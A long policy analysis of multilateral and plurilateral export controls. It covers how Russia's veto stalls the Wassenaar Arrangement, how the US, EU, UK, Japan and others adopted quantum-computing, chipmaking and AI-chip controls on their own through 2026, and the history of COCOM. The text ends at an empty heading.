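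Organisations that already had rules for suspending or expelling members were able to act against Russia. In March 2022 the Council of Europe expelled Russia under a provision of its statute, and in April the UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by a two-thirds vote. A body that works by consensus can also adopt such a rule in advance. In January 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the forerunner of the OSCE, agreed that it could act without the consent of a state that had committed clear and gross violations of its commitments. It used the exception that July to suspend Yugoslavia. All the members, including Russia, had accepted the rule before they knew exactly how it would be applied. Wassenaar's founders had this precedent when they wrote the Initial Elements four years later, but they did not include a similar rule.

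Other members can isolate Russia informally by declining to meet its delegates separately, sharing intelligence through other channels and keeping it out of the rotating offices, but these measures do not affect its vote.

### What leaving would cost

The other members cannot remove Russia, and formally ending Wassenaar would presumably require Russia's consent. But the Arrangement is not a treaty, so nothing in international law would stop the United States, Japan and the European members from leaving and founding another group.

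Copying the existing lists would be the easy part of setting up the new group. It could immediately adopt more than 1,000 dual-use entries, then add the chip and quantum items and appoint the same specialists to maintain them. COCOM's lists also remained in use after COCOM ended.

The lists' standing as what Molnár calls "a global standard" would be harder to copy. Non-members can adopt the lists without much political embarrassment partly because they come from a group that includes India, South Africa and Russia and names no target. The same text from a club of American allies would confirm the suspicion that export controls exist to preserve rich countries' lead. Some governments would adopt it anyway because their firms want access to Western technology. Others might keep using the last Wassenaar edition even as it goes out of date.

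It is also far from certain which members would follow. India waited seven years for admission and might not want to leave for a group directed at Russia, one of its main arms suppliers. South Africa voted with China on the 2022 UN resolution against "undue restrictions". If such members stayed, they and Russia would make up a smaller Wassenaar Arrangement that kept the name and possibly the secretariat. Exporters might then face two competing lists.

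Losing Russia's own commitments would matter less, because Russia has a reservation about the Dual-Use List and the other members have reasons not to send it sensitive notifications.

Staying in the Arrangement with Russia means that Russian specialists can read any draft entry a government submits to the Experts Group. They can learn from it which technologies the other members consider militarily important and where current controls have gaps, possibly years before any control takes effect. A procurement agency could use that time to buy what it needs. Members can avoid this by preparing the most sensitive proposals elsewhere, but each proposal they withhold makes the Arrangement a little less useful for technical work.

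Most members evidently still think it is better to stay. SIPRI found no significant effort to dismantle the existing instruments in 2025. The main benefit of leaving would be the freedom to adopt the blocked controls, which members can already do under national law. They could change their minds if Russia also began to veto routine updates to the control list. Computer thresholds would then fall behind the market, ordinary servers would need licences, and companies would press their governments to abandon the list. Russia has let these updates through so far, perhaps because it values its veto in a working Arrangement more than a paralysed Arrangement that other members have reason to leave.

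## Adopting controls without the blocking member

Governments whose proposals Russia has blocked can still control the items under their own laws. Since 2023, a growing number have agreed on wording among themselves and adopted it in parallel. These controls are plurilateral, meaning that some members of a regime adopt them without the consent of all.

Trade lawyers call the group behind these controls "Wassenaar Minus One", and it has no fixed membership. The American law firm Covington names Britain, France, Spain, Canada and Italy as the United States' partners in the group. Covington also writes that "a few other States" joined Russia in vetoing additions, so the name may exaggerate how united the arrangement's other 41 members are.

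### One entry on several national lists

The entry for quantum computers shows how a plurilateral control spreads. These machines calculate with quantum bits, or qubits, and governments fear that large ones could break common forms of encryption. Whether a machine needs an export licence depends on its number of qubits and the error rate of a basic two-qubit operation called C-NOT. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence only if that operation fails at most once in 10,000 attempts. From 100 to 199 qubits, the limit is once in 1,000. The limit loosens in further steps because a larger machine can be useful even if it is less accurate. Every machine with 2,000 or more qubits needs a licence.

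The willing governments agreed on such numbers in unpublished talks. Each then added the entry to its own law when its procedures allowed.

| List | Quantum computers controlled from | American recognition as equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Mid-2023 | 6 September 2024 |
| France | March 2024 | 6 September 2024 |
| United Kingdom | April 2024 | 6 September 2024 |
| Canada | July 2024 | 6 September 2024 |
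| United States | September 2024 | |
| Japan | September 2024 | 17 September 2024 |
| EU common list | November 2025 | Given to individual states only |

The entry therefore appeared on the last of these lists about two and a half years after it appeared on the first. The lists also differed slightly. In September 2024, for example, Spain had the matching control on the computers, but the United States did not recognise it as having one on the related software.

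Japan started in July 2023 by requiring licences to export 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment to any destination, with easier procedures for 42 countries and territories it trusted. In September 2024 it added quantum computers, certain scanning electron microscopes, and know-how for gate-all-around transistors.

### The American licence exception

The United States adopted the quantum entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a rule that took effect on 6 September 2024 and also covers chipmaking tools and 3D printers for metal parts. By Covington's count, the rule created 18 entries and revised nine. Most of the new entries have a 9 as the first digit after the letter, as in 4A906 for quantum computers, so that exporters can tell them from entries that a regime has agreed on.

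The rule requires a licence for every destination, including close allies. Officials apply a presumption of approval for allies and a presumption of denial for China and countries under an American arms embargo. They judge applications for other destinations case by case.

License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) then removes the licence requirement for countries that have an equivalent control of their own. Suppose that in late 2024 an American company had orders for a 150-qubit machine with an error rate of one in 2,000. It could have shipped the machine to a Canadian university without applying for a licence, because Canada controlled the same machine. It would have needed a licence to ship to a South Korean university, and would probably have received one. It could have expected a refusal if it applied to ship to a Chinese university.

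Which countries qualify depends on the item. The first version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) named eight countries besides the United States. The version that the Bureau of Industry and Security dated 1 November 2024 named eleven. A selection of the items shows how uneven the coverage was:

| Item | Qualified on 6 September 2024 | Added by 1 November 2024 |
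|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, UK | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Norway |
| Know-how for gate-all-around transistors | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, UK | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Norway |
| Certain dry etching tools | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, UK | Denmark, Finland, Norway |
| Masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography | Italy, UK | Finland, Norway |
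| 3D printers for metal parts | Italy, UK | Finland, Norway |

Only Britain, Italy, Finland and Norway qualified for everything in the November version. The Netherlands and South Korea, two of the most important suppliers of AI hardware, qualified for nothing in either version. The Netherlands had controls on some chipmaking tools by then, so a country's absence from the table does not prove that it had no controls. Every EU state has since gained many of the same controls through the EU's common list, but exporters can use the exception only for destinations the bureau has named.

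The exception rewards governments for keeping up with American controls by letting their universities and companies buy American goods with less paperwork. The reward is modest, since a close ally would normally get its licence anyway. Eligibility depends on what a country's control list contains, not on how strictly its officials license exports. That hardly matters for American goods, because a Canadian owner would still need an American licence to send the machine on to China, but Canada alone decides whether to license exports of its own products.

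The rule had to work around American laws written for controls with multilateral backing. The bureau normally controls such items on national security grounds, but this time it added regional stability as a second ground because no regime had agreed to the entries. Covington suggests the bureau needed the second ground for the items to count as "critical technologies" when American officials review foreign investments. The 2018 export control statute also requires the government to keep trying to get these technologies onto the relevant regime's list, so the United States formally treats its plurilateral controls as a stopgap.

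### How the EU changed its common list

EU governments at first acted separately. Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state put extra items on a national list, and Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* names the Netherlands, France, Spain and Italy among the countries that adopted such controls.

National lists work poorly in a single market. Apart from certain sensitive items, dual-use goods move freely among EU countries, so a buyer who needs a licence in Spain could look for a seller or a shipping route in a member state without the control. Article 10 partly addresses this. Once the European Commission has published a compilation of the national lists, other member states can require licences for items on them, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. But each state decides whether to use this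 power, and companies cannot easily predict when one will.

The Commission wanted one control list for all 27 member states, and in 2025 it found a way to add the blocked items. On 23 May the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". On 5 June the Commission sent its draft regulation to the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. It consulted national experts a week later and adopted the regulation on 8 September. Neither institution stopped it during the scrutiny period, and the new list took effect on 15 November, less than six months after the member states' declaration.

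The memorandum attached to the draft *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) attributes the small number of changes that the regimes made in 2024 to "the behaviour of Russia". This is more direct than the Commission's white paper of January 2024, which only relayed reports of Russian obstruction.

Covington's *The EU's strategic use of sanctions and export controls in 2026* (2026) calls this update a turning point. Until then, the Commission's annual revisions had mostly copied the regimes' decisions.

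### Whether the law supports it

The European Commission can amend the list without new legislation only because Article 17(1) of the Dual-Use Regulation gives it that power. The article requires amendments to conform with commitments that member states, and where applicable the EU itself, "have accepted as members of" the export control regimes or by ratifying a treaty. The Commission argues in its memorandum that these include commitments that the states have made as Wassenaar members but that are not yet on the Wassenaar list.

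The wording of Article 17(1) gives this argument some support, because it refers to commitments states have accepted and does not mention decisions a regime has taken. Wassenaar members may control more than the shared list requires, so nothing in the Arrangement prevents 26 of them from promising to do so.

But accepting a commitment as a member of a group ordinarily means accepting it towards the group. Here EU governments made a declaration to the Commission, and the Arrangement as a whole had agreed to nothing. If the condition is read to let EU states create a Wassenaar commitment by announcing one, it hardly limits the Commission. The states could add almost any item they agreed on, even one with no connection to conventional weapons. That is a problem because the EU treaties let the legislature delegate power only within limits that the legislature itself has set. The second recital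 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) is also hard to reconcile with this reading, since it places decisions on controlled items "within the framework of internationally agreed dual-use controls".

Cyprus is in the EU but not in Wassenaar, so it cannot have accepted any commitments as a Wassenaar member. The word "also" in the declaration lets Cyprus accept them simply as an EU state, and may have been chosen for that reason.

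This objection is weaker than it looks because it would also apply to earlier updates of the common list. Cyprus has never belonged to Wassenaar, and several EU states, including Estonia and Romania, are outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, yet the Commission has for years added both regimes' decisions to the list for all 27 states. That established practice treats "Member States" in Article 17(1) as those that belong to the regime in question. The doubtful step in 2025 was counting a promise made outside the plenary, which would be just as doubtful if Cyprus were a member.

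The Commission's reading is arguable but strained, and it has held so far because every government wanted the result. The most likely challenger is a company that has been refused a licence to export one of the new items. It could ask a national court to refer the question of the regulation's validity to the EU's Court of Justice.

The EU has escaped Russia's veto, but it still needs its own members to agree. All 27 governments made the 2025 declaration, so any one of them could presumably have prevented it by staying out. Hungary took part, although it had often resisted EU measures against Russia.

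### The second round, in 2026

The EU used the same route again the following year. A Council working party had a draft of the 2026 update on its agenda in January and a revised draft in April, according to the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026). Cyprus, which is outside Wassenaar, held the Council's rotating presidency while governments discussed which controls to add beyond Wassenaar's. The Commission adopted the update on 14 September. It published the update as Regulation 2026/2288 on 19 November, and the list took effect the next day, according to *Check your material master*, a guide by the customs software maker AEB.

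The regulation includes the regimes' 2025 decisions and adds controls that go beyond them (Bollhalder, 2026, *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*). AEB lists equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography and its masks, machines that clean single wafers, and tools for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals that can replace others in a chip's finest wiring. The update also adds some advanced computing chips, including chips with "one or more digital processing units", according to The Brussels Times. The American entry for AI chips uses the same phrase, so the EU probably drew on that entry.

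In Europe, controls on chipmaking tools are likely to matter more than controls on chips. European companies design few AI processors, and an Nvidia server exported from Rotterdam is normally already subject to American rules. But Europe makes some of the chipmaking equipment that is hardest to replace.

In July 2026, between the two drafts and the final text, the Commission argued for keeping its power to amend the list. The legislature had granted that power for five years from 9 September 2021. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts seven uses in that time, six to update the list and one to exclude Russia from the EU's general export permits. It sees "a clear need" for another five years but does not ask for wider powers. It describes the 2025 commitments as ones that the states undertook as Wassenaar members and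 does not discuss whether Article 17(1) covers them.

The report was due in December 2025, nine months before the period ended, and came more than seven months late. The extension is tacit, so it happens unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and the delay may have no legal effect. But the Commission adopted the 2026 update a few days after the first five years ended, so the update depends on the extension as well as on the disputed reading of Article 17(1).

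Legislators could remove the doubt by rewriting the article. Until they do, each new round of controls will rest on the same legal argument. The European Commission is evaluating the whole Dual-Use Regulation and took comments until 15 October 2026, according to its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*.

Britain no longer takes part in the EU list but has kept its own controls close to it. It adopted national controls on emerging technologies in 2024 and replaced them in regulations that took effect on 16 December 2025, a month after the EU's update. For 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced changes to controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, in line with Britain's "wider international commitments". The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November,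 and they were due to take effect on 1 December, according to the updated text in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). That is only eleven days after the EU's list. Exporters in Northern Ireland remain under the EU's rules, so the United Kingdom must keep two lists aligned within its borders.

### The coalition against Russia

A larger group had already shown that supplier states could act quickly without Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and 38 partners imposed broadly similar export controls on Russia and Belarus. The partners were the 27 EU states, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Taiwan took part from an early stage, although it cannot realistically join Wassenaar. Apart from Russia, the only Wassenaar members outside the coalition were Argentina,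 India, Mexico, South Africa, Turkey and Ukraine.

The United States gave its partners a reason to join. Under its foreign direct product rule, it can require an American licence for some goods made abroad with American technology. In 2022 it applied such a requirement to exports to Russia but exempted countries that adopted similar controls, so a Japanese or Dutch company could deal only with its own government. American regulations still contain the list of exempt countries, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746*. The later IEC exception works similarly, but the penalty for countries that do nothing is much weaker.

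Most of the coalition's members acted within weeks, partly because they began by restricting goods already on the regimes' lists and so had little to draft. When investigators later found ordinary Western parts in Russian missiles and drones, the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up a common list of 50 high-priority goods. The four identified these goods by customs codes, which are less precise than technical thresholds but familiar to any customs officer.

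Russia has nevertheless kept obtaining Western electronics through countries outside the coalition, including China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also united the coalition. Governments that restricted exports to Russia within weeks have taken years to agree on controls for quantum computers, even though those controls would apply to all destinations and not target any coalition member.

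### Speed and gaps

The first governments to adopt a plurilateral control act faster than Wassenaar could, but the last ones do not. The quantum entry took about as long to reach all 27 EU states as CSIS expects Wassenaar to take to add a new technology. The second round was quicker, with EU officials having a draft in January 2026 and a binding list in November. That is close to the usual interval between a December Wassenaar plenary and the EU's next update, so blocked items now follow the same annual timetable as agreed ones.

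Differences between lists are harder to remove. In January 2026, two months after the common EU list took effect, Flanders was already preparing a new national control, according to the Austrian Parliament. The Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia also have their own catch-all rules, which require exporters to get permission to export unlisted goods if they have grounds to suspect certain dangerous uses (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

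Even a single control list can produce different rules in different languages. In June 2026 a Council of the European Union document set out corrections to eight language versions of the EU list, including the Dutch one. One of the errors was a mistake about a type of filter, which the 2025 update had introduced into the entry for chipmaking equipment. The correction describes this error as substantive, so for several months exporters reading different language versions could have reached different conclusions about the same machine.

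Ten Wassenaar members are neither in the EU nor in the American table of November 2024: Argentina, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. Some may have adopted part of the package under their own law. South Korea matters most for AI hardware because of its memory chips and advanced factories. India could become more important as its chip industry grows. Trading hubs such as the Emirates and Singapore would have to copy either the American or the European version of a plurilateral entry, and would visibly take a side by doing so.

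### What companies gain and lose

Companies have reasons to favour common controls. A Spanish maker of quantum computers that needs a licence is at a disadvantage against a Belgian competitor that doesn't, and the common EU list removes that difference. Mondaq describes the risk of a "patchwork" within the single market, and EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* presents the 2025 update as a way to end it. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* adds a political argument from the Dutch technology sector, that a state such as the Netherlands is less exposed to outside pressure if all 27 member states adopt a control together. It also quotes the Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis, who calls the step "vital for the economic security of European companies".

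It also reports a warning that China, which restricts exports of critical minerals, could retaliate. That warning deserves weight because European toolmakers sell to China and depend on its materials, while all the allies share the benefit of the controls.

The more routine complaint is about paperwork. EU states authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024, about 3% of all EU goods exports, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). Exporters have to check their products again every time the list changes. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* advises companies to reassess their business and update their compliance programmes. A firm that operates in both the US and the EU also needs to know that the American 4A906 and the European 4A506 both refer to quantum computers.

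The American exception is particularly complicated because it varies by country and by sub-entry. In Covington's example, a company could use it to send Canada every item in the entry for certain specialised electronic components, but could send Australia only those in the first paragraph. Even the bureau seems to have lost track of these differences. The first version of its table let exporters send Japan software for two kinds of etching tools. The November version limits that permission to software for two other products, which that row of the table does not cover. This looks like a copying mistake, but a cautious exporter would have had to ask the bureau.

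Know-how is even more troublesome because, under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States can count as an export to the colleague's country. The 2024 rule exempted most existing employees. Companies could also keep sharing gate-all-around know-how with existing Chinese staff if they reported on it annually. For quantum technology, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a broader permit that also covered new staff, again with annual reports, and asked for comments on the effects of withdrawing it.

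### No common reporting

Governments have been much better at sharing the wording of their plurilateral controls than the information that would help them apply it. Wassenaar members promise to report refusals only for items on the Wassenaar lists, which leaves out the blocked items. If Japan refuses to license the sale of a scanning electron microscope to a suspicious buyer, no Wassenaar rule requires it to warn Britain or the United States, or requires them to report it if they approve a similar sale. Officials may well pass on such warnings privately. EU governments must consult one another about recent refusals, and this duty now covers the items added in 2025 and 2026.

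The governments that support these controls also have no regular meeting of their own to settle what an entry means or when to raise a threshold. A quantum threshold of 34 qubits will become outdated, as the old computer thresholds did. Each government will then have to amend its own list, and until all have done so, some companies will need licences for machines that their competitors can sell freely.

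## How far AI chip controls depend on the United States

The United States introduced the main controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, and other supplier states later matched those controls in part. The plurilateral lists are a partial exception, since Spain, France, Britain and Canada controlled quantum computers before the United States did. But they were working with the United States at the time, and quantum computers are not used to train today's AI models. COCOM also depended on American power, even though every member had a veto.

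### How the United States held COCOM together

In COCOM's first years, Western Europe was rebuilding with American aid, and Congress made that aid conditional on controlling exports. Under the Battle Act of 1951, a country that knowingly let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc could lose its aid. The president could make exceptions and regularly did, so the law worked mainly as a threat.

The threat weakened as Europe recovered. In 1957 Britain abandoned the "China differential", the extra restrictions that COCOM members had applied to China since the Korean War, and most other members soon did the same. The United States kept its much stricter embargo on China for more than another decade, largely alone.

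Washington's later leverage came from its technology and its market. Foreign companies often needed an American licence to re-export goods with American parts. From 1985, American law also gave countries outside COCOM easier access to US technology if they adopted comparable controls. Switzerland and Finland were among those that qualified. The 2024 licence exception relies on the same incentive. Washington also used access to its market as a punishment, imposing import bans after the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale.

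### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The limits of American leverage became clear when the United States tried to stop its allies from helping build a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. British, German, Italian and French firms had contracts to supply turbines and compressors. The turbines needed rotors made by the American company General Electric, or by the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique under a General Electric licence.

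In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that used American licences. COCOM's lists did not cover this equipment, so the other members had never agreed to withhold it.

The allies refused to comply with the ban. France ordered its companies to deliver, and Britain forbade firms to obey the ban, using a 1980 law against foreign interference in its trade. The United States cut several of the companies off from American goods, but they kept shipping. European leaders also resented that Reagan kept selling American grain to the Soviet Union while asking them to give up industrial exports. He lifted the ban in November 1982 in return for little more than a promise to study tighter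 controls on trade with the East.

American pressure worked better on Japan and Norway five years later, probably because neither government defended the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale. Allies gave way when they were caught breaking a rule they accepted, but not when Washington tried to impose a new rule that they thought was wrong and that would eliminate jobs in their countries.

ASML depends more on the United States than Alsthom-Atlantique did in 1982, which is an important limit on the comparison with AI hardware. Alsthom-Atlantique already knew how to make the rotors and needed no further American help. ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego and would need years to replace its American suppliers, if it could replace them at all.

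### The American rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on AI hardware on 7 October 2022. Wassenaar had not decided on them, and no ally adopted the same controls at the time. Besides the chip thresholds, the rule restricted the supply of equipment to Chinese factories making processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, flash memory with at least 128 layers, or the more advanced kinds of working memory.

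The rule also required Americans to get a licence before helping such a factory, even if they worked for a foreign company. Within a week, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

Wassenaar could hardly have produced this rule even if Russia were not a member, because a control designed to hold back one named country conflicts with the Arrangement's own clause that it will not be directed against any state. Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

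In October 2023 BIS tightened the chip thresholds and extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, to make it harder to route chips through them. It also began requiring licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea, to the controls.

### How American law reaches factories abroad

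Export controls ordinarily apply to goods leaving the country that issued them, but the foreign direct product rule applies to some goods that have never been in the United States. BIS can require a licence for a foreign-made product if the product results directly from specified American technology or software, or if a major component of the factory that made it does. Each version of the rule adds a condition, such as a particular buyer or destination.

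In a June 2026 case, two German subsidiaries of the engineering company Bosch needed American licences for sensors and automotive software they made in Germany, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The plants relied on chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers that were direct products of American technology or software, and BIS counted these as major components of the plants. Bosch also knew that Huawei or one of its affiliates would be an end user. Together, these facts brought the products under a 2020 version of the rule that covers sales to Huawei.

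Bosch had not obtained the required licenses, and BIS fined it about $36 million. According to BIS, the company's small team for American export controls lacked the expertise to deal with the new rule. Bosch had reported the violations itself, and the Justice Department declined to pursue criminal charges.

Germany had no say in this. The United States could enforce its rule because Bosch needs American customers and equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory also depends on American tools. In 2020 the rule also led TSMC to stop making chips for Huawei, then one of its largest customers.

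But the rule depends on what the manufacturer knows about the buyer. Huawei later obtained TSMC-made parts for its AI processors through an intermediary. Researchers at CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had acquired more than two million of them, enough for about a million of its best processors at the time.

### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

The first important Dutch restriction had its legal basis in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the pressure to impose it came from the United States. EUV machines were already on the Arrangement's shared control list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to send one to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. After months of American lobbying, the Dutch government let the licence expire in 2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

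The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines were harder to restrict because the shared list did not cover the relevant models. American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an unpublished understanding in Washington in January 2023. Japan's equipment controls took effect that July and the Dutch controls in September. The Dutch controls covered some tools for depositing thin layers and ASML's newer immersion DUV machines, which project light through a film of water to print finer patterns.

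Neither government named China as a target or copied the American restriction on citizens who help advanced Chinese factories, and each kept its own officials in charge of approving or refusing sales. The Netherlands also did not restrict two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which Chinese chipmakers could still use to make fairly advanced chips.

In October 2023 the United States claimed control over exports of those two models to advanced Chinese factories, even if the machines contained only a trace of controlled American content. The claim did not apply if the exporting country controlled the machines itself. In September 2024 the Netherlands added both models to its own control list, which tightened Dutch controls but moved licensing decisions for these ASML machines from Washington to The Hague.

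BIS offered a similar incentive in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt.

### Equipment sales and Chinese output

China bought much more chipmaking equipment after the controls began. The figures below for total purchases come from SEMI, the industry's trade association, and the others come from ASML's annual reports.

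| Year | China's equipment purchases | ASML's sales to China | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | €10.2 billion | 36% |

China's share of sales at Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker, rose from about a quarter to more than 40% over roughly the same period. Chinese companies were stockpiling in case the controls tightened, and they were also building factories for older kinds of chip, which the controls mostly left alone. ASML was also filling a backlog of Chinese orders. Sales could therefore have risen even if the controls kept the best machines out, but the figures do show that allied toolmakers lost little revenue from their governments' cooperation in those years.

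In October 2025 a US House committee on competition with China reported that Chinese firms had bought $38 billion of chipmaking equipment from the five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Some of these purchases suggest gaps between the national rules, because the committee found that foreign toolmakers had sold to some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply.

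Chinese customers' share of ASML's revenue has since fallen, to about a fifth by late 2026, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Stockpiling can explain part of the decline, since companies that bought machines early need fewer later.

China's total output of integrated circuits rose from 324 billion in 2022 to 451 billion in 2024, according to its statistics bureau. Most of these are simple chips for appliances, cars and phones, so the total is a poor measure of its AI chip production. SMIC has also made more advanced processors without EUV. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made using DUV machines and repeated exposures. This method takes more steps than EUV and tends to produce more defective chips.

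AI processors are a better test, but estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. According to its specifications, that chip has about 80% of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so Kessler's maximum would equal some 160,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025 is four times that, though it covers several years.

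If those figures are roughly right, the controls on equipment and memory have limited China's own production more than the chip controls have limited its purchases. But Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly. Revenue at Naura, the largest, doubled between 2022 and 2024 to about 30 billion yuan. The controls don't explain all of this growth, since China had subsidised the industry long before 2022, but they gave Chinese factories a strong reason to buy from local firms.

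### The worldwide chip rule and its withdrawal

The United States made the chip controls alone, so it could change them without other countries' agreement. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied to exports of advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Countries in the top tier could buy chips largely without licences, those in the middle tier could expect approval up to a cap, and those in the bottom tier, which included China and Russia, could expect refusals.

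The standard cap for a country in the middle tier was 790 million TPP in total through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap amounted to roughly 50,000 of them:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

The tiers also divided Wassenaar's membership. Seventeen members joined the United States in the top tier, along with Taiwan. Russia was in the bottom tier, and the other 23 members, including Poland, Switzerland and India, were in the middle. Poland and Germany belong to the same single market and export control regime, but the rule gave them very different access to chips.

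On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS stopped enforcing the new requirements but left the text in the regulations. According to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), BIS did not formally repeal the rule until late 2026.

The informal withdrawal left exporters unsure whether an older licence requirement still applied. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The 2025 rule moved part of this requirement to a different section of the regulations, and BIS then stopped enforcing the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS settled the question on 31 May 2026,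 more than a year later. The requirement had applied throughout, so an American firm had always needed a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for example.

### Selling some chips to China

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on direct sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security had reviewed export applications under a presumption of denial. From 15 January it reviewed them case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

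| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Policy for direct exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

The new ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 TPP at which the control begins. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20.

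To export a chip to China or Macau, a company must already sell it in the United States, and its shipments there may not exceed half the quantity it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. A company that has delivered 100,000 H200s in the United States could send at most 50,000 to China. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must keep military and blacklisted users from accessing the chips, including over the internet.

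At the same time, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imported chips in this performance range, with exemptions for most domestic uses. He linked it to his earlier announcement that the government would allow H200 exports in return for 25% of the revenue. The chips come mainly from Taiwan and have to pass through the United States for testing, so the tariff is a way to collect that share. The tariff also makes it harder to persuade allies that the controls are only about security.

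The change may not have led to many sales, because China has put up its own barriers to favour domestic suppliers. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia was forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026). It had earned about $17 billion there in its financial year to January 2025, before these changes, but American controls alone do not explain the fall.

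### Controls as bargaining chips

The United States has also traded a control for concessions from China. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended American restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business in which they hold at least a half stake. Less than two months later, BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of trade negotiations with Beijing. The suspension now runs through 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

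The rule would have covered Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips and has a blacklisted Chinese owner. The day after BIS announced the rule, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions, citing concerns about its management and denying that it was acting for the United States. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of chips. The US suspension of the rule took effect in November, and the Dutch government suspended its own order nine days later. Nexperia does not make AI hardware, but the Dutch government would have reason to consider this case before placing new controls on ASML.

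The United States has relaxed some controls but tightened others. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese firms from getting around the controls by renting computing power abroad.

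The licence requirement for those five countries generally does not apply to American-owned buyers, although exporters must report the sales. A French cloud company building a data centre in Malaysia would appear to need a licence that an American competitor would not. The exemption may be defensible on security grounds, since American officials can supervise American firms more easily, but it also gives those firms an advantage. French officials suspected other COCOM members of seeking a similar advantage.

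### The MATCH Act

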